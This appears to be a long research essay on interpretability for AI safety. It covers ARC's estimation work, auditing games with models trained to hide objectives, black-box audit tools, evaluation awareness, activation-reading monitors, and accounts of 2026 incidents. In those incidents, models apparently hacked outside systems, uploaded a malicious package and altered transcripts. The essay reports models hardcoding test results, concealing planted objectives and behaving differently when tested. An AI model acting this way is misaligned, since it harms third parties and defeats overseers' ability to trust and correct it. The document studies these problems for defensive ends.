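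None of ARC's other successes involves a trained network. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, matched sampling on several classic counting problems, such as estimating what fraction of true-or-false assignments satisfy a random logical formula. These problems have no learned weights, so they need no advice. In June 2026 Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem that does need advice, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Progress on trained networks has been slow even when people analyse them by hand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reported that the largest one ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

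### A stronger conjecture fails

During 2026 ARC also tried to get around the lack of a definition of "mechanistic". After N runs, sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/N, and the sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3, … is infinite. An estimator whose error fell even slightly faster could have a finite total. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator with a finite total always exists. If so, researchers might have found mechanistic estimators by searching for finite totals. AI systems work much better with a formal target like that than with an informal idea.

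Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator queries the random computation, and it means the main version, which counts computing time, is very likely false. ARC had spent about a person-year on the problem, which the team now calls a strategic mistake, mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would have a good chance of solving it soon anyway.

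Hilton and colleagues treat the result as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle. That is reasonable, because the counterexample doesn't rule out an estimator that matches sampling without beating it. The proposed substitute was imperfect anyway, since quasi-Monte Carlo often beats sampling by the same measure without being mechanistic. But the principle still depends on the word "mechanistic", which nobody has been able to define, and this makes the principle hard to prove or refute and hard to hand over to AI systems.

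### Training on an estimate

ARC's partial result has one application so far, in distillation, where a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Normally both networks process sampled inputs, and training reduces the difference between their outputs. Wu and colleagues instead calculated the expected difference from the two sets of weights and adjusted the student to lower it, a method they called mechanistic distillation. The teacher was 16 neurons wide with random weights, the student was 8 wide, and both had four hidden layers.

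The student learned well, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues suggest the estimates may have become less reliable as the student's weights stopped being random. They credit Fischer and colleagues with an earlier example, in 2022, where covariance propagation was enough to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

These experiments show that a network can improve by training on an estimate made without sampling its behaviour, and that training can work despite the estimator's errors. In both cases the target was average performance. Nobody has yet used a mechanistic estimate to train away a rare failure, which is the reason for wanting mechanistic training. A natural next test would be a random network with a rare failure planted in it, but planting the failure would also add the kind of structure that needs advice.

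In Winer's full plan, developers train a model to lower its estimated catastrophe rate. The plan also has to handle real inputs. Nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework, so ARC would learn about the inputs from samples and analyse only the model mechanistically.

This clearly helps in simple cases. Suppose inputs follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean that is really 0, and failure means an input above 3. The true failure rate is 0.135%. Counting failures among 1,000 samples gives a typical error of 86% of that rate. Estimating the mean from the same samples and calculating the rate from the normal curve cuts the error to about 10%. The gain depends entirely on the inputs being normal, an assumption that failed badly for activations in Parulekar and Liu's tests.

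The plan also has an optional component, mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

None of this gives a failure rate for a language model already in use. Those models are transformers with trained weights and text inputs, while the proven method covers MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. If ARC is right that the advice has to come from watching the training, even a working method could not be applied to a finished model unless its developer had kept enough of a record to replay the training.

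## Auditing and debugging with partly understood models

Interpretability researchers already apply incomplete methods to the language models that people use. They have used partial findings to uncover planted objectives, trace strange behaviour to faulty training data and investigate real security incidents. However, black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, often do just as well, so these results don't establish that researchers needed to look inside the model.

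### From small circuits to production models

A typical success in 2022 was finding a circuit in a small model, such as the one GPT-2 Small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2023, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer, and in 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Attribution graphs followed in 2025. They estimate how much each active feature contributes to a particular output, directly or through other features.

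Anthropic's researchers used this method to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model already represents "rabbit" as a possible ending for the second line. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same plan in Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A researcher who wants to show that models plan ahead can choose one of those prompts. But explaining a particular failure requires studying the prompt that caused it, and the graph for that prompt will probably explain little.

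Sparse autoencoders also leave out a lot that affects a model's performance. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions in 2024, the model's predictions became only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Individual features can still be real and useful.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' messages. Simple probes did better. The team has since turned from reverse-engineering whole models to present-day safety problems, as it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. But unlike a sparse autoencoder, a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. If autoencoders have an advantage, it should appear when investigators don't know what they are looking for, as is usual in an audit.

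### A model with a planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues set up such an audit as a game. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams did.

The objective involved reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring answers lower when they advise people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

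Teams can't play the game again once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues replaced them with AI agents, which can start over as often as needed. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the planted documents, but failed with one trained on data without those documents.

Given this dependence on the data, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder may have served mainly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents. Their own version of the game supports this concern. Agents that could search the pretraining data, which contained the planted documents, often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any of the setups. For example, it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that reward models are biased.

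Agents that could search both the pretraining data and the data from later training did worse than agents with the pretraining data alone, because they assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly looked there. So an auditor with the right data may not need interpretability, but can still fail by searching in the wrong place. Outside auditors often have no training data, and newer tools helped in that situation.

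### Putting activations into words

Several of these tools train one language model to describe another's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware that it is being evaluated?" It learns from examples where researchers know the answer. For instance, if they instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, its activations should reflect that instruction. *LatentQA* introduced a method of this kind.

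Activation oracles have two obvious weaknesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10%. The question can also suggest an answer. In one test, a model had given a bad answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle invented an explanation about making brand names memorable.

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

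1. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector, h, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces its own version of the vector, ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both models to make the squared distance between h and ĥ smaller.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 is perfect. Before this training starts, both models learn from summaries written by Claude, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variance remains unexplained.

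The training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the two copies could, for example, develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Many of the statements are nevertheless false. When the model read a text about Korean history, one description mentioned a historical source that the text didn't contain. Statements were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. More training didn't make the descriptions more truthful. These checks compare the descriptions with the text the model was reading, because nobody has a verified account of what the model was thinking.

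One can still test whether a description captures something that affects the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of Opus 4.6's plan to rhyme with "rabbit" so that it referred to a mouse. They converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt described a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model much more likely to give an odd number.

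The tool also helped in the auditing game. Agents that could only chat with the model and read the descriptions could find the cause of its behaviour without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical successful run, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions that linked this to known biases of reward models. However, the agents didn't discover significantly more of the individual biases, and the tool gave no benefit to agents that could search the pretraining data alone.

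The result also depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which to choose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. When autoencoders were trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, their output often mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

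### Black-box tools on 56 models

A tool that works on one planted objective may fail on others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a benchmark from 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. For one model in each pair they used only examples of evasive answers, and for the other they used a stronger method that also penalized confessions.

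The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was auditing and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
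| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

All but the last of these tools are black-box. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In the second technique, it writes what a user might say next. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. None of these techniques helped until a second AI model generated many varied prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the agents often used the techniques badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never tried it.

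Tools that read or change activations helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model.

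They did help in individual cases. One model's responses were sceptical of AI regulation when they discussed specific laws. Agents that could only chat with the model identified this in 1 of 16 runs, while agents with a sparse autoencoder did so in 8. Features related to regulation and criticism of government prompted them to ask about AI policy. But the autoencoder was not necessary, since agents succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either of two black-box tools.

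Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the activation-based tools helped find this behaviour. However, when the model wrote messages as a user, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. These messages revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

An internal tool can also find the right evidence without helping the auditor. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features in this model for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

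Black-box tools don't always work best. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game in which models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and black-box access wasn't enough to identify them. Their own benchmark may also be too easy for both kinds of tool, because narrow training on one behaviour leaves clearer traces than a problem that develops gradually. The results also partly depend on how well Claude Haiku 4.5 used each tool, so a more capable auditor might learn more from the same activations.

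### Tracing odd behaviour to its cause

Debugging starts from a behaviour someone has already noticed, so there is certainly something to explain. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the natural language autoencoder's descriptions for five such conversations. The descriptions mentioned the language of the answer long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

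In the Russian case, the word "vodka" in the user's message probably did not cause the switch. The descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples combined a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

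The researchers got their hypothesis from interpretability and confirmed it by ordinary inspection of the data. A developer could have searched for mismatched languages without looking at activations, and might well have thought to do so after seeing the Russian answers. The case shows that the tool was useful, but not that it was necessary. The tool's false statements did little harm because the researchers needed only one true explanation and could check it against the data.

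In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was still reading the question.

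The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A black-box test could easily have shown that the model ignores surprising tool results, but it would have been much harder to tell from such a test whether the model had planned this.

### Models that know they are being tested

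Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It became a serious problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic called its most aligned model at the time. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Sonnet 4.5 was far better than its predecessors at recognizing tests, so researchers couldn't easily tell whether it was well behaved or only behaved well when it suspected it was being watched. They eventually concluded that it wasn't being malicious.

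Anthropic's interpretability team investigated by steering the model's activations away from evaluation awareness while it took the tests. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic later derived the steering direction from pairs of similar prompts, where only one prompt in each pair stated that the model was being tested. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods for Sonnet 4.5.

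The black-box alternative is to make the tests more realistic, but testers can't tell from the outside whether the model still recognizes them as tests. Steering gives testers a second way to check, and it doesn't require a full understanding of how the model recognizes tests. However, if the model also represents the possibility of a test in some other way that the steering doesn't affect, that representation might still be the only reason it behaves well.

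Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked in Opus 4.6's activations for signs that it suspected a test without saying so. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each answer and counted the answer as test-aware if any description showed such a suspicion. By this measure, more than 5% of answers were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of these 10, the model's written output never mentioned a test. For comparison, they found signs of awareness in two of 50 real programming sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

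The measure also changed as it should in their experiments, rising when they steered the model towards awareness and falling when they steered it away. When they rewrote the tests to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations. This makes it useful for comparing two versions of a test.

The measure doesn't reliably show how often the model is aware. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing. It samples only 50 tokens from an answer thousands of tokens long. If 1% of an answer's tokens carried signs of awareness, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time.

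### Investigating the 2026 security incidents

The hardest test so far came from real incidents. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

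Anthropic first thought that Claude had mistaken the internet for a simulation, as the model had repeatedly written in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down while working). Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, after a longer investigation that also covered a fourth incident. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

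Most of the evidence for the new explanation came from black-box experiments. The investigators restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it was given. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed fresh copies of the model the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time. These copies were much more likely to recognize that a system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

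The investigators learned less from interpretability than from changing what the model saw and watching what it did, even though interpretability seems well suited to finding out what a model believes, since the model's own account may be misleading. Anthropic describes its analyses of the activations as weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state indicated.

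Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 before its release had rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had noted that the model sometimes acted recklessly or destructively to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability indicated it knew these actions were transgressive. This finding was correct and concerned the same kind of behaviour as the later incident, but the company acknowledged in September that the audit had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

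One reason was that Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. When Anthropic built one after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The auditors knew that the model could be reckless, but they couldn't tell from that which situation to try, and they hadn't thought of this one.

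Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, starting with simple signs of internet access such as web addresses, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in 70 million. Most of the other runs probably gave the model no chance to do anything similar, so this rate is weak evidence of how Mythos 5 would behave if it had the chance.

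Another incident in July shows what investigators can do without looking at activations. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated using about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations or interpretability, and that METR could not query the main model involved. METR found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Activations might have been harder to falsify, but nobody has shown that current tools could have made sense of them in an incident of that size.

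### Monitors that read activations

A monitor has to detect bad behaviour as it happens, usually from what the model writes. This is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the July incidents, those that read the chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's claims about a simulation led them to classify it as causing no real harm.

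Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, writes that tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. He doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with probes on activations, followed by an AI reviewer, AI investigators and people.

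Probes are well suited to this because they take little enough compute to check every token. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The runs in the Anthropic incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so investigators could apply the autoencoder only to selected passages. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score by cheating. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has an interest in the result.

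A monitor can be useful even if it misses many cases. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a day and misbehave in ten of them. A probe that catches 60% of the misbehaviour and wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand would produce about 1,006 alarms, six of them real. Another AI system could easily review that many tasks, and the company would stop six incidents that it might otherwise have missed. The probe would miss the other four.

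The case for reading activations is strongest when a model doesn't write down its reasoning or writes something misleading. The published incidents don't yet prove that reading activations is necessary. Anthropic found that its new live monitors would have reliably caught the behaviour, and that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 to block cyberattacks would have stopped the three main incidents. The company had switched such filters off for the tests.

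### Explanations of random networks

Besides missing evidence, interpretability tools can find things that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis covered so many regions of the salmon's brain that some appeared, by chance, to respond to the people's emotions.

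The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, using random weights instead of trained ones. It tests whether the network's activity on 300 sentences from film reviews correlates with whether each review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual test of statistical significance, even though a random network has learned nothing about films or opinions. With a threshold of 5%, 200 such tests would produce about ten false discoveries on average. A standard correction removes most such errors.

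A probe trained on the same random network also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance. In this case the network did contain real information about sentiment, because even random arithmetic preserves some of the differences between the words in positive and negative reviews. Other researchers have found apparently interpretable features by training sparse autoencoders on random transformers, and have found circuits that seem to explain random networks.

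The remedy is to run the same analysis on a comparison network. If a method gives equally good results when the weights are random, its results on the trained network are not evidence of anything the network learned. For an audit, the more useful comparison is a similar model without the suspected behaviour. For example, when Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to misalignment that they didn't have, and the agents auditing them wasted time on false leads.

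Causal experiments are better evidence than correlations, but they can still mislead. If two parts of a network can each produce a behaviour alone, switching off one changes nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it plays no role. Several incompatible explanations can also fit the same experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the more fundamental problem, since more data of the same kind won't settle which explanation is right.

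Some of the successes pass this kind of test better than others. The explanation for the Russian answers led to a prediction about the training data, which the researchers confirmed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had real programming sessions as a comparison for their measure of evaluation awareness. Nobody has an equivalent check for claims about what Mythos 5 privately believed during the incident.

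### What a clean audit leaves open

Incomplete tools work best where mistakes are easy to discover and a miss leaves things no worse than before. In debugging, a false lead takes up some time, and developers can confirm a real one by checking the data or changing the input. In auditing, a confirmed hidden objective is reason enough to reject a model. A monitor that catches some incidents is an improvement as long as nobody relaxes the other safeguards because of it.

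An audit that finds nothing is much harder to use. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and an audit would find it 58% of the time, the success rate of the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark. Even if the audit never raises a false alarm, 4.5% of the models that pass will have a hidden objective. On the hardest models in the benchmark, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, 8% of the models that pass would have a hidden objective, only slightly less than the 10% before the audit.

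Results in real audits could be worse, because the agents had two advantages in the benchmark. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the agents never had to decide whether there was anything to find. They could also submit ten guesses and succeed if one was right. In a real audit, someone would have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was right.

Repeating a clean audit doesn't necessarily help either. If each attempt independently found a hidden objective 22.2% of the time, ten attempts would find it 92% of the time. But some tools can barely detect some behaviours, as with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, and another ten attempts with the same tool would miss them for the same reason. To know how reassuring a clean result is, a developer would need to know how often the tool misses the kind of problem that the model might have. Benchmarks only measure this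 for problems that researchers have thought of and planted, and the failure that mattered in Mythos 5 arose in a situation that nobody had thought to test.

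## Whether partial understanding of a network yields a usable number

Auditors can learn facts about a model without learning how often it will fail. In principle, they could calculate the failure rate from what they have found. ARC has tested how hard this is with AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that it published in January 2026. Explanations of networks this small should be the easiest to turn into numbers, but ARC has done so for only a few of the smallest.

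Hilton works through three of them, which ARC trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read their input one number at a time. After each number x, the network updates its list of hidden neurons h by the rule

h ← ReLU(Wh + ux),

where W and u contain weights. After the last number, a third set of weights turns h into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

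For ARC, explaining one of these networks means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. A bad estimate requires no analysis of the network. If there are ten positions to choose from, anyone can guess that its accuracy is 10%. Hilton asks whether analysis can improve on such a guess at least as efficiently as sampling does.

### Ten weights

The smallest of the three networks has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest number is the smaller one. A hand-built version that never makes a mistake shows how this works. After reading x₀, its two neurons hold x₀ and −x₀, with any negative value replaced by zero. After reading x₁, they hold x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, again with any negative value replaced by zero. With inputs of 3 and 5, the neurons go from (3, 0) to (2, 0). The output weights turn this into a score of 2 for the first position and −2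 for the second, so the network correctly picks the first.

The trained network does almost the same thing with slightly different weights. The second position's score minus the first's is

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

and the network is right whenever Δ has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which neurons are active. Doubling both inputs doubles Δ, so only the direction of the point (x₀, x₁) from the origin matters. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, each with its own coefficients.

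In four of the wedges the coefficients differ, but in a direction that can't cause an error. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, and there the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network's decision boundary, where Δ = 0, therefore makes an angle of about ½ × 1/2,048 radians with that line in each wedge. All errors fall between the boundary and the line. Since every direction is equally likely, the error rate is

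(2 × ½ × 1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000,

which is very close to the measured rate.

This analysis took a handful of arithmetic operations. Sampling would take 13,000 runs on average to produce one error, and about 1.3 million to measure the error rate with a standard error of 10%. The analysis also shows that the errors come from pairs of nearly equal numbers.

Hilton regards this network as fully understood. By ARC's standard, full understanding requires an explanation with no more bits of surprise than training needed to select the network. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in the four harmless wedges adds 4, and finding them almost equal in the other two adds 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about what training needed.

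However, knowing that the network subtracts one number from the other would not have been enough to calculate the error rate. If the subtraction were exact, the network would never make a mistake. The error rate depends on the small mismatch between the coefficients, which someone had to measure.

### Thirty-two weights

The next network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking the regions one by one would no longer count as an adequate explanation, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. ARC instead looked for approximate symmetries in the weights, which reduce the number of separate checks.

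This gave two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different amounts of compute depending on which symmetries they exploit. Both roughly match the efficiency of sampling. Hilton is less sure that ARC fully understands this network than that it fully understands the first one. The analysis also let ARC build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time, with about 150 times fewer errors than the trained network.

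### Four hundred and thirty-two weights

The third network has 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has identified what five of the neurons do.

Neurons 2 and 4 track the largest number so far and receive almost no input from the other neurons. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. Their sum is always the current maximum. If the sequence begins 4, 9, 7, their values go from (0, 4) to (4, 5) to (9, 0).

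Neurons 1, 6 and 7 each hold the difference between a maximum and the newest number. Neuron 7 uses the maximum of the whole sequence so far, neuron 6 leaves out the second-newest number, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-newest. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the second-largest then becomes the maximum. For example, leaving 9 out of the sequence 4, 9, 7 lowers the maximum to 7.

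ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that calculates such a maximum for each of the ten positions. It is right 99% of the time, and its error rate is about a fifth of the trained network's. It is larger than the trained network, with 22 hidden neurons and 726 weights.

So ARC has a correct account of several parts and a design that works better than the original, but it still can't calculate the 95.3%. Hilton gives three reasons:

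- Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, so they do not separate into small circuits.
- ARC has not matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one.
- The formulas for the five neurons are approximate, and ARC has not tracked the error, which matters more for the more complicated neurons.

The first problem affects every answer, because the scores are weighted sums over all 16 neurons. The third problem would remain even if ARC had a formula for every neuron. The network makes a mistake when the combined deviations from the formulas are larger than the gap between the correct position's score and the highest score of any other position. To predict how often that happens, researchers would need to know how large the deviations are and whether they tend to occur when the gap is small.

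One could use the hand-built network's 99% as an estimate of the trained network's accuracy. That estimate would be 3.7 percentage points too high, and about 30 random runs would typically give an equally accurate one.

A single estimate can also be close by luck, so ARC's public challenge requires a method that works on many versions of the network. Entrants can add enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, estimate the accuracy of each noisy version, and average the squared errors. The method must be at least as accurate as sampling with the same compute. Always answering 99% would fail, since the answer would not change with the weights.

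### Attempts at the challenge

Readers of ARC's post soon started analysing the third network. One found that a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and on how long ago the largest appeared, accounts for 99.2% of the variation in four neurons. That reader hadn't yet looked at large parts of the network and didn't know how it tracks the second-largest number's position.

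Keane took the analysis further and found that the network seems to record positions with a pattern of activity that rotates as the sequence goes on, and the output weights convert the pattern's angle into a position. A second pattern, about a quarter as large, helps distinguish the largest number from the second-largest. Removing almost any neuron greatly harms performance, so the network uses nearly all of them.

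Keane also found that the accuracy rises to 100% if all the inputs except the two largest are set to zero, so the errors must depend on the other eight inputs. Like the subtraction explanation of the ten-weight network, an explanation that covers only the two largest inputs can describe how this network gets the right answer but not what makes it fail.

In reply, another commenter asked Keane to use the analysis to estimate the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then showed that the network becomes a linear calculation once one knows which neurons are active at each step. This made the calculation easier to study but did not produce an estimate.

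A participant in ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge later claimed, in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, to have solved the problem exactly. An AI-written summary of the participant's private code gives an accuracy of 0.953019 calculated from the weights, and the same six digits from sampling. Independent sampling would need tens of billions of runs to be reliable to the sixth digit, so both figures more likely come from the same sampled inputs. The summary also doesn't compare error with compute, which the challenge requires.

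Christiano wrote in the same discussion that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be "a huge milestone" for ARC. In the abstract for *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31 August 2026, Hilton (2026) still called it surprisingly difficult to match the performance of sampling on such networks. Nobody has published a method that meets the challenge. Hilton expects that a solution would have to combine feature analysis with the symmetry-based checking that worked on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to carry out most of this.

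### Proofs that use whatever is understood

Compact proofs avoid part of this difficulty because they only have to guarantee a minimum accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies for their small transformers, which pick the largest of four numbers. Each strategy pairs a program that calculates a number from the weights with an argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy. The hard part is finding a program that is much faster than testing every input but still gives a useful number.

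The best of the faster proofs uses the fact that the attention step takes a weighted average. To prove that the model is correct on the input 7, 20, 35, 12, for example, it only has to check sequences that contain 35, end in 12 and otherwise use only 35, 12 and at most one of 7 and 20. It therefore considers combinations of three numbers instead of four. Shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for whatever they no longer check together.

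| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |
| A cruder simplification of one component | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.0003% |

The unexplained dimensions are the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. The shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation and have fewer unexplained dimensions. Their guarantees are looser because the explanation isn't exactly true of the model.

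The last three proofs in the table take about the same amount of arithmetic, so the difference between them comes from how they handle what is left unexplained. The averaging trick is an example. Suppose two components add to the correct answer's score. If one of the input numbers is odd, the first adds 10 and the second adds 0, and if it is even, the reverse happens. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case for each component separately guarantees only 0. Moving the part of the second component that depends on this number into the calculation for the first restores the full 10. In the real models, a similar change raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

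A guarantee can be trivial even when the actual error is small. The models' bias toward larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern in the same component, so simplifying the component as a whole causes little error. But the component is a product of several weight matrices. When a proof simplified each matrix separately, its worst-case limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial.

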